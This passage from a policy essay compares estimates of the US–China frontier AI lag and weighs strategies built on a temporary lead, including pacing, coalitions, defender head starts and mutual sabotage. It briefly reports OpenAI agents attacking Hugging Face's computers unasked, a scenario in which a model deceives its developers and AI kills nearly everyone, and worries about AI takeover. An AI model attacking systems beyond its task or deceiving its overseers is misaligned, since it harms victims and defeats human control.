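Ahmed's figure is a forecast, and forecasts on this subject have a poor record. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from that spring, predicted that China would match American models within the year. In December, the best Chinese model was still seven points behind on Epoch AI's scores. The commentary also argued that matching American models on benchmarks would matter less than the American advantage in computing power.

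Only two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, were well ahead of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's list in mid-August 2026. Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than Google's best model and about one to two points higher than the best from xAI and Meta. The best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were within a point of each other, a gap equal to less than a month of progress and well inside the margin of error. A single company's lead over its nearest American rival is therefore much shorter than the national lead over China.

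### Eight points, four months or seven

From January to May 2026 the best open-weight model was on average eight points behind on the ECI. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, the gap should be

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

Yet Epoch AI reports a lag of four months. Most of the difference comes from how it decides that two models are equal. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It treats an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This low threshold shortens the estimated lag, which rises to six months when Epoch AI instead requires the open-weight model's central score to be higher.

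The remaining month or so probably comes from assuming that the frontier rises steadily, when it rises in jumps. From December 2025 to April 2026 it rose at about 18 points a year, and at that pace eight points take a little over five months. Epoch AI also notes that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, differ by about eight points.

The four-month figure is the age of the newest American model that the follower might plausibly equal. A government that wants to know how long its advantage lasts should prefer the six-month or seven-month figure, because it has no reason to give its rival the benefit of the doubt.

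### Looking back and looking ahead

All of these lags measure how long ago the leader passed the follower's present level. The time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level depends on the follower's speed, not the leader's. Catching up fully takes longer still, because the leader keeps improving.

METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, and records the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In Mozilla's fit, closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models do, a gap of 0.8 doublings. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight ones.

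- Closed models passed the present open-weight level 0.8 × 5.5 = 4.4 months ago.
- Open-weight models will reach the present closed level in 0.8 × 3.9 ≈ 3 months.
- They will draw level with closed models in 0.8 ÷ (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months.

The last figure is very sensitive to the two growth rates. On the ECI, the forecast depends on which Chinese model the trend starts from. From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3, the best Chinese score rose by about 12 points a year, slower than the frontier's 14, so on that trend Chinese models would never catch up. From DeepSeek-V3.2 to Kimi K3, it rose by about 17 points a year, and on that trend they would catch up in roughly a year and a half. Both trends are too short to trust.

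Completed cases of catching up are more reliable than projections. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the highest-scoring model on Epoch AI's index, on 9 June 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, scores higher than Fable 5 on the index that Raschka uses. A Chinese company therefore took at most 148 days to match Fable 5. This measure is the closest to a weapon's diffusion lag, since it runs from the leader's first release to the follower's.

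### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of Kimi K3's lag at release range from a week to more than four months, depending on the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* compares Kimi K3's benchmark results with those of three American models released 7, 37 and 49 days earlier, and notes that at face value it had caught up. Raschka puts it 95 days behind at launch, while on Epoch AI's scores it was 133 days behind.

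Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) against using a single set of benchmarks for all models, because each benchmark is useful only for models of a particular era. Once the leading models can answer nearly every question on a test, it can no longer distinguish between them, and a follower that scores as high appears to have caught up.

Companies can also train models specifically to do well on public benchmarks. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their makers work harder to improve their public scores. *The best Chinese LLMs offer* raises the same suspicion about Chinese models, citing a 01.AI model whose score fell on new questions. If this is common, public scores understate the lead.

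DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest sign that scores can overstate a model's usefulness. On Epoch AI's scores of September 2026, it was only 34 days behind the frontier when it was released, and many people took it as proof that China had caught up. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They say Kimi K3, by contrast, can do many of the coding and agent tasks (work in which a model takes a series of actions on its own) that produced Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. The estimate of R1's lag also depends on the scores used. Epoch AI's earlier study, with older scores, never found a gap below four months, and Raschka's index puts R1 130 days behind.

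The lag may also differ by skill. Researchers have measured software engineering far more than other work, and Mozilla's estimate is based almost entirely on it. The lag could be four months in coding but longer or shorter in chemistry, persuasion or military planning, and an average over many benchmarks would hide the difference.

The estimated lag also depends on which Chinese model is evaluated, because a well-known model can be much further behind than the best one. On Epoch AI's scores, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released on 24 April 2026, was more than eight months behind, while Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, was five months behind. This may explain some of the difference between CAISI's estimate of eight months and Epoch AI's estimate of four.

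Every public estimate also leaves out models that companies keep to themselves. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. OpenAI's o3 gives some idea of the size of this effect. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Kimi K2.5 was the first Chinese model to pass it, nine months after the release but 13 months after the announcement. Chinese companies may also hold back models, though their habit of publishing weights suggests that they do so less.

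Private tests and unreleased models both point to a longer lead than the shortest estimates. A reasonable range for late 2026 is four to eight months between the best models each side has released, and perhaps a few months more counting American models that only their makers can use.

### Chips and export controls

The largest American advantage is in computing power, or compute. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China since October 2022. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a single year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

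Yet a ninefold advantage in compute has produced a lead of only months in the quality of released models. Chinese developers have made up much of the difference through efficiency and by waiting. On Epoch AI's rough estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, and came within two points of it less than six months later. Compute therefore matters more for reaching a new level first than for reaching one that somebody else has already shown to be possible.

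Parrack argues that the compute advantage will matter more as AI improves. A country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and so develop the next model faster. It can also put more AI workers into its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces. This is plausible, and it means that a lag in months understates the lead. If two countries have equally good models, the one that can run nine times as many copies is stronger, just as a state with hundreds of armed drones is stronger than one with three. Parrack also considers that the advantage could shrink if China pools its compute while American companies keep theirs separate, or if export controls fail. Smuggled chips already supply some of China's compute, though there is no reliable public count.

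### Distillation, theft and published research

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer reproduces much of the stronger model's behaviour without the leader's weights, data or computing bill. But distillation can't begin until the leader gives outsiders access to its model, so keeping the model private delays it. Training on copied answers alone moves a model towards the stronger one's ability, but not far beyond it.

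The release of Kimi K3 turned distillation into a major political dispute. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, describes a year of unsettled policy arguments coming to a head within days. *America First* is more measured. It concludes that Kimi K3 certainly borrowed something from American models, but adds that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that American laboratories now use to design their own. Published research therefore shortens the follower's lag and also gives the leader some of the follower's best ideas.

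Open weights erode a lead further, because anyone can download the finished model and adapt it. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that runs AI models for customers, now processes more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers handled in late March. Any state can close most of the gap at once by downloading a published model, even if it could never have trained that model, but it doesn't learn how to build the next one. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the training-data information that the formal definition of open source requires.

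Theft could end a lead much faster. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that American AI companies are too insecure to protect their most valuable models from a hostile state. The main example is from July 2026, when the security company Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employee accounts. That break-in doesn't show that a thief could have taken a model's weights, which companies usually protect more heavily than staff accounts. But a state that did steal the weights could use the same model as soon as it set it up on its own chips. Stolen designs for a stealth fighter saved China little time because it still had to learn to build the aircraft, a step that a stolen model doesn't require.

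### Home-grown and American-derived capability

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how much of China's progress would continue without American help. They separate home-grown capability, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, from American-derived capability. The latter comes from smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, researchers who return from the United States, and the use of American models to speed up Chinese research. They single out distillation because its effect may be large and because American companies could do something about it. They want to know what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down, and measuring the lag while those companies are moving at full speed does not show this.

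The size of the American-derived share would change the answer a great deal. Suppose that Chinese models improve by 12 points a year, that they are five points behind, and that the American-derived part of their progress stopped tomorrow. The time they would need to reach the present American level is

5 ÷ (12 × (1 − s)) years

where s is the share of progress that comes from the United States:

| American-derived share of progress | Time to cover five points |
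|---|---|
| None | 5 months |
| A quarter | 7 months |
| Half | 10 months |
| Three quarters | 20 months |

Nobody has measured s. *America First* quotes a rough breakdown of Kimi K3's sources by Gavin Leech, an independent researcher, but doubts that Leech would be very confident in it. We can't infer s from Kimi K2.5's low training cost either, because clever engineering, distilled data or both can make a model cheap to train.

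These sources of help would also end at different speeds. If American companies released nothing new, distillation would still help Chinese models until they neared the level of the best American model on sale, and then help very little. Smuggled chips would keep working for years, and returning researchers would keep what they know. Blocking distillation might therefore lengthen the lag somewhat, but China would still have most of its chips, all of its engineers and every paper already published.

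## Which AI strategies depend on a temporary lead?

Governments and companies could use a temporary lead in AI to overpower rivals, set international terms, do safety work or repair defences. These uses need leads of different lengths, and some depend mainly on a lead in models while others depend mainly on a lead in chips. In late 2026 the best American models were roughly four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones, while the American lead in chips was several years.

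### Decisive strategic advantage

The best-known version of this idea is in *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. He asked whether the first project to build an AI far more capable than people would be so far ahead that nobody could stop it. He called a lead large enough to dominate all rivals a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom was analysing how a project might gain one, not recommending that anyone try.

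His answer depends on how far the leader is ahead of the next project and on how long the "takeoff" lasts, meaning AI's rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days, a rival a few months behind is too late. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably be in takeoff at once. If it lasts months or years, either outcome is possible.

To judge how large the lag might be, Bostrom listed the dates on which states acquired important technologies. These are some of his cases, with the lag worked out for the runner-up:

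| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic (fission) bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen (fusion) bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 1 year |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 3 weeks |
| Missiles with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years |

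The hydrogen bomb figure understates the Soviet lag. The 1953 Soviet bomb drew only part of its power from fusion, and the Soviet Union first tested an equivalent of the American design in 1955, which makes the lag three years. Spying also sped up the Soviet atomic project, probably by a year or two.

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, but the Soviet Union did not have as many warheads as the United States until the late 1970s, so in that sense the American lead lasted a generation. Other countries took longer than the Soviet Union to get the atomic bomb. Britain tested one in 1952, 7 years after the United States, followed by France in 1960 (15 years), China in 1964 (19), India in 1974 (29), Pakistan in 1998 (53) and North Korea in 2006 (61).

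The United States did not turn its nuclear monopoly into lasting dominance. Bostrom says it could have tried to, either by threatening to destroy any rival's nuclear programme or by using its bombs as a bargaining chip to create a world government that alone held nuclear weapons. In 1946 Washington tried something like the milder second option with the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused. Bostrom thinks human governments hold back for reasons such as fear of failure, moral limits and internal disagreement, and that a superintelligent AI with the same advantage might not.

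In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended that the United States and its allies be the first to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything). He thought AI could plausibly do the work of AI researchers by 2027, with superintelligence soon after, and he expected the American government to take charge of the effort. He argued that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive in war as the American-led coalition's technology was against Iraq in 1991. The United States could then offer other countries, including China, a share in the peaceful benefits if they accepted its terms.

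Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a lead of one or two years instead of one or two months, partly so that it could spend an extra six months on safety research in the middle of the takeoff. He expected theft to end the lead early, writing that without much tighter security, American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, forecasts how such a lead might shrink. Chinese spies steal a model from a fictional American company early in 2027, and by autumn China is about two months behind. The Americans then find signs that their newest model is deceiving them and must decide whether to slow down. If they carry on, AI eventually kills nearly everyone. If they slow down, they build a safer model, but a small committee controls it.

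Several of the same people wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. They describe the earlier scenario's two outcomes as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power, and they do not expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead or to slow down by choice. They also object to the strategy's best case, in which the winner keeps control of its AI, because a tiny group of people would then command the world's only superintelligences for some months.

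### A coalition that sets the terms

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one". The democracies would secure their chip supply, build quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority and share its benefits with any country that supported the coalition. As more countries joined, the holdouts would find it better to accept the same bargain than to compete.

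Amodei did not say how long this would take. His later writings are more precise about when the lead matters than about how long it must last. In a Wall Street Journal article, Amodei (2025) and Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, wrote that the incoming Trump administration could establish a "historic advantage" for the free world, and predicted AI smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields of science by 2027. In January 2026, as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity and that the critical period would very likely fall within those years. His argument therefore depends on the chip lead lasting beyond the arrival of very powerful AI. If powerful AI came ten years later than he expects, China might already have caught up in chips.

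Anthropic has since set out two scenarios for 2028 in a policy paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI so they can shape its rules and norms. According to HODL FM, a news site that quotes the paper, Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could "lock in" a 12-to-24-month lead in models if they act now. That is about three times the lead they had in late 2026. Anthropic adds that such a lead would improve the chances of meaningful cooperation with China on safety.

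The paper explains why the present lead in models is so much smaller than the lead in chips. It cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei would reach only 4 per cent of the total computing capacity of the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese developers stay close anyway because they smuggle chips, rent American computing power in foreign data centres and distil American models. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that in July Anthropic asked Washington for tighter export controls and blamed unauthorised distillation for the shrinking gap. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up.

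Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants Washington to restrict, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. The advice may still be right, but the 12 to 24 months is the company's own estimate of what its preferred policies would achieve.

American policy could also end the lead. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, describes a choice between a transactional approach to Beijing and strong enforcement of the controls on chips and computing power. The firm expects something in between. A coalition strategy that needs several years of strict controls therefore depends on a policy Washington has not settled.

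Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead should cover, how large it should be and how long it should last. He points out that a slightly better model does not by itself produce military domination, which also requires factories, energy, engineers and allies, and he asks how China would respond to an overwhelming American advantage. These objections concern the weakest step in the strategy. Amodei explains how to get a lead and what the final bargain looks like, but says little about how a lead in models would make a nuclear-armed rival accept the bargain before the lead runs out.

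### Spending the lead on safety

Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier AI development to gain time for safety and security work. Amodei (2026) argued for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, for two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which had sped up progress since the summer. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

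He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, so that others can check its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
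3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thought slowing down would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers, but that researchers could now learn a great deal from studying current models. He also thought the United States would not necessarily lose its lead in a coordinated slowdown.

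In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejected a halt, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His main new idea was a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself.

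#### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project has used its own model of AI progress to estimate the delay from several such measures. Most of the figures come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), and the last comes from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026).

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One training run postponed by six weeks while research continues | 2–3 days |
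| 14-day waiting period throughout the takeoff | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it automates nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |
| Cap of 15 per cent on computing power for improving capabilities, from January 2027 | About a year |

The estimates come from one group's model and have wide ranges. Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. Still, the waiting period that Amodei recommends would provide a few months, well short of the year or two he thinks would greatly reduce the risk. The 15 per cent cap comes closer to that. It would make companies move most of their computing power to serving customers and safety research. In an illustrative breakdown by Larsen and Dean, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research, so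 the cap would cut that work by about three quarters.

Larsen and Dean think even a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use that year to set up a longer-lasting agreement. Lifland says that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the American lead over China is far shorter. He doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. Neither he nor Amodei explains how he reached his figure, so their disagreement rests on judgement about how hard the research is. The disagreement matters for policy because a lead could cover one or two years only with luck, and could not cover many years.

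#### How a lead limits pacing

A country that slows down alone can safely do so only until its rival is about to reach the dangerous level first. Let D be the number of months the leader would need to reach that level at full speed, G the rival's lag in months, and q the rival's speed as a fraction of the leader's full speed. The rival needs (D + G) / q months, so

longest delay = (D + G) / q − D

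Suppose that the dangerous level is 12 months away, the upper end of Amodei's warning, and that China is six months behind. If China normally moves as fast as the United States, the result depends on how much of its progress stops when American companies slow down:

| Share of Chinese progress that stops | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| A quarter | 12 months |
| Half | 24 months |

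In the first row, the longest possible delay equals the lead. A delay of a year or two is possible only if China slows as well, which could happen without a treaty. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. The size of that effect is unknown. The longest possible delay would also use up the whole lead, since both countries would arrive together. To keep some of its lead, as Amodei wants, the United States would have to end the delay earlier.

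The lead in computing power could extend these limits. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research roughly 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The United States could therefore give up some of its lead in models, match the speed of Chinese research with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety and security. The speed estimate assumes that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power, a guess about how well research can run in parallel.

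Parrack also thinks that pacing could protect the lead. American companies cannot yet keep out a determined state, and a lead that spies can copy overnight is illusory, so improving security might be worth months of delay. Racing also causes delays. OpenAI lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Parrack thinks a steadier pace might lose the United States little or no time. That is plausible for small slowdowns, but a company that cut its capabilities research by three quarters would surely fall behind its earlier schedule.

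#### Burning the lead, or giving it up

Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026) describes a fallback plan if a global pause is impossible. Companies that take safety seriously would agree to pause for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasts, which is two or six months in Alexander's examples. They would spend that time on alignment research, meaning work on making AI do what people intend, and release a superintelligence just before the others could. Waiting until the last moment would let them use the most advanced AI in that research. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but hard to improve on if a global pause fails.

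This version depends on a lead among companies, which can be much shorter than the lead between countries. A single company outside the agreement, American or Chinese, could end that lead. The companies would also have to know how close their rivals were, and public tests can't show what a rival is keeping private.

The AI Futures Project instead wants the United States and China to make a deal in 2029, called Plan A, that would delay superintelligence until 2040. It expects superintelligence in 2030 without the deal. Under the deal, governments would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up, so the United States would deliberately give up its lead.

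The plan could still need a lead at the start. In the scenario, the two countries reach the deal before they regulate seriously at home, but Lifland and colleagues now think it may be better to begin with American regulation and expand it. They offer four options, roughly in order of difficulty:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models
- minimum shares of computing power for customers (perhaps 70 per cent) and for published safety research (25 per cent)
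- a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, perhaps ones that finished training nine months earlier
- a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would enforce

They recommend choosing either the second or the third option, but not both. For the last option, their example is a limit of 1 per cent existential risk a month, which would add up to about 11 per cent over a year.

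In this domestic-first version of Plan A, the lead has to last only until other countries join. Lifland recommends starting with a pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it can without losing, while trying to slow China down. This fallback, which the group calls Plan B, depends on the lead as Amodei's plan does, but with less of the lead left.

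Amodei is comparatively confident in the November essay. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage that it can take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks the precautions Anthropic proposes are inadequate.

### A head start for defenders

A developer can also use its lead to help the people who protect software and infrastructure. If its model is unusually good at finding security flaws, it would give the model first to those who can fix them and release it more widely later. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, called this differential access in 2025. Anthropic tried it in April 2026, when it limited its Mythos model to selected organisations, including makers of widely used software, so that they could find and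 fix flaws.

The US government seems to have had a similar aim that summer, when it briefly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Jacob Helberg, the official behind an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, said the purpose was to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026). Such a restriction gives US defenders a head start at the expense of defenders elsewhere, who run much of the same software.

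How long the head start must last depends on how quickly software flaws can be fixed and the fixes installed. Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. Customers must then install the fix. Microsoft repaired the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, but two months later the attack still crippled computers without the fix around the world, including many in British hospitals. AI can speed up finding and fixing flaws much more easily than it can speed up the replacement of a hospital's old machines. A few months may be enough for major browsers and cloud services, while power stations and medical equipment could need years.

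Theft or a leak would end the head start early. So would an open-weight model of similar ability, which might appear within months and which nobody could withdraw. Publishing a fix also shortens the time available, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

Software flaws that defenders repair during a lead stay repaired after rivals catch up, whereas a coalition that gains military superiority loses it at that point. A short lead is therefore more useful to defenders than in any of the other strategies, provided that they use the time. The same reasoning applies to defending against disease, though vaccine factories and better ventilation take far longer to build than a software patch.

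### The expectation of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject any bid for dominance through AI because they expect rivals to sabotage it before it succeeds. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

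*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state racing ahead in AI endangers everyone if it loses control of the technology. If it keeps control, it could gain a "strategic monopoly" and subject other states to its will. Both outcomes threaten a rival's survival, so the rival has reason to act first, and it has the means to do so, from covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run to physical strikes on data centres. Because sabotage is fairly easy, the paper holds that this form of deterrence, which it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), already describes the position of the leading AI powers. It proposes making MAIM more stable by announcing clearly which acts would lead to which responses, putting data centres far from cities and letting each side see into the other's.

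If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, the danger of attack grows with the size of the lead. A few months' advantage in coding tools would hardly justify attacking another great power. A rival would have the strongest reason to destroy the militarily decisive lead that Aschenbrenner wants. Hendrycks and colleagues don't object to leads in general. They want the United States to make its own chips, use AI in its armed forces and keep advanced chips from terrorists and small hostile states.

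Their historical examples are weaker than the argument. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both countries built nuclear weapons. States have carried out such attacks, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but only against countries without nuclear weapons. A threat to attack data centres is less credible when they belong to a state that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

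In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that a state may be unable to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. Satellite images do not show better algorithms, and a false alarm could start a war. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, argues in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that MAIM lacks the certainty that made nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear attack is easy to recognise, but states have not agreed on which training runs would justify sabotage. Destroying a data centre may also only delay a project that keeps copies of its models elsewhere.

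Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that states have long deterred one another without exact red lines, and that spies could learn a good deal about a rival's project. Their reply addresses the objection that deterrence requires perfect information, but not the worry about speed. If AI went from automating research to superintelligence in a few months, a government would have only those months to detect the change, agree on what it meant and attack.

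Some opponents of a race have adopted the idea in a different form. Plan A includes mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side could destroy the other's AI chips if the other side broke the agreement. Mowshowitz calls this a version of MAIM in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The threat is more credible under Plan A because the two sides would have agreed in advance on what counts as a violation and opened their research to inspection.

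### Length and type of lead

| Strategy | Type of lead | Length required | What would end it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage, as Bostrom analyses it | Over all rivals, in the most capable AI | Longer than most of the takeoff, so anything from days to years | A rival whose takeoff overlaps |
| American-led race to superintelligence (Aschenbrenner) | Over China, in models and research secrets | 1–2 years, including about six months for safety | Theft of models or methods |
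| Coalition of democracies (Amodei, Anthropic) | Over China, in chips first and models second | 12–24 months in models, and several years in chips | Smuggling, rented chips, distillation or looser American controls |
| Pacing by democracies (Amodei) | Over China, in models, with computing power in reserve | Enough to cover an extra 1–2 years, less whatever China also slows | Theft, failed export controls or a company that refuses to slow down |
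| Burning the lead (Alexander) | Over the nearest company outside the agreement | Whatever exists, with two and six months as examples | A hidden or faster rival |
| Domestic-first Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Over China, in models, until a deal | Long enough to negotiate, then none | Failed negotiations |
| Head start for defenders | Over attackers, in access to the best tools | Months for well-maintained software, years for old infrastructure | Leaks or an equivalent open-weight model |
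| Deterrence by sabotage (Hendrycks and colleagues) | None, but each side must be able to detect and damage the other's project | None | A project too fast or too well hidden to stop |

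## Do the weapon delays support those strategies?

The weapons record includes delays of 28 years and delays of four months, so it can support almost any view of how long an AI lead will last. One could argue from armed drones that the lead is safe for years, or from the war in Ukraine that it is nearly worthless. Both arguments have weak premises, and some uses of AI have no parallel among weapons.

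### The argument that a lead will last

The hopeful argument has four steps:

1. Iran took about 13 years to field an armed MALE drone after the United States did, and Russia took 19.
2. Frontier AI is at least as complex as an armed drone.
3. Rivals take longer to copy a more complex technology.
4. An American lead in frontier AI will therefore last for years.

The dates are accurate, though China may have needed only ten years. But for much of that time the followers had no pressing need for the weapon. Russia had little use for slow aircraft that a strong air defence could shoot down. Chinese AI companies, however, have watched a product succeed since 2022 and are trying hard to match it. Their closest parallel in the weapons record is a capable rival at peace that has seen a weapon work, and a reasonable range for that rival's delay is two to five years. A defender of the argument could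 accept that correction, because even two years would be long enough for most of the strategies.

The claim about complexity is true of making a frontier model but mostly false of running one. Training takes enormous computing power and, like building a jet engine, know-how that few people have. But the finished model is a file that a competent company with enough chips can run soon after getting it, whereas the buyer of a Reaper still needs pilots, mechanics, a runway and satellite time. Complexity also predicted timing poorly for weapons, since China took about as long to field a stealth fighter as an armed drone.

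A bigger problem is that researchers have already measured the copying lag for AI, so there is no need to estimate it from weapons. The best released Chinese models are four to eight months behind the best American ones, even though the United States has roughly nine times as much computing power. Weapons are still useful for predicting what nobody has measured, such as how long armed forces will take to use AI at scale and whether the American lead in chips will last.

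The length of a lead matters only if the rival fears or needs the capability. The United States had almost no rivals in armed drones until about 2014, but this gave it no leverage over Russia or China, which had modern air defences.

### The argument that a lead will vanish

The opposite argument also has four steps:

1. Russia and Ukraine have usually copied each other's cheap or software-heavy systems within 18 months.
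2. Frontier AI is mostly software.
3. Software spreads faster than hardware.
4. A lead in frontier AI will therefore be gone within months.

Dotterrer (2026), in *You Can't Stockpile AI*, reaches the same conclusion from the history of AI. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain and research scientist at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, argues that the cause is "idea fluidity", meaning that AI algorithms cross borders freely through publications, open models and researchers who move. When Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, volunteers produced improved versions within weeks. He contrasts AI with the atomic bomb, which only nine countries have built even though the physics of fission has been in textbooks for most of a century. This is because states can withhold enriched uranium and the machinery to make it, whereas the materials for AI are on sale around the world. Dotterrer concludes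 that the advantage will go to whichever country moves fastest from an available model to a system in the field.

Paul Scharre of CNAS reaches a similar view in *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), arguing that the United States once had major leads in stealth and precision weapons but will not have one in drones or AI. His main evidence is the 39-day war with Iran. American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes, yet Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft and kept its hold on the Strait of Hormuz. Scharre adds that cheap drones and AI let small states and armed groups do far more damage than they once could. He still thinks the United States can remain the leading military power if the Pentagon adapts.

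The Iran war is good evidence about drones but weak evidence about frontier AI. Iran's best-known attack drones don't need an advanced AI model, and Iran did so much damage because it had thousands of cheap weapons.

The 18-month figure has a similar weakness, because it comes from two armies at war. The United States took 55 months to use its copy of the Shahed-136, and it was at peace for most of that time. The record for copied software is mixed. Automatic lock-on spread from one side to the other within months but took two to three years to reach use at scale, and Russia has struggled to match Ukraine's Delta system.

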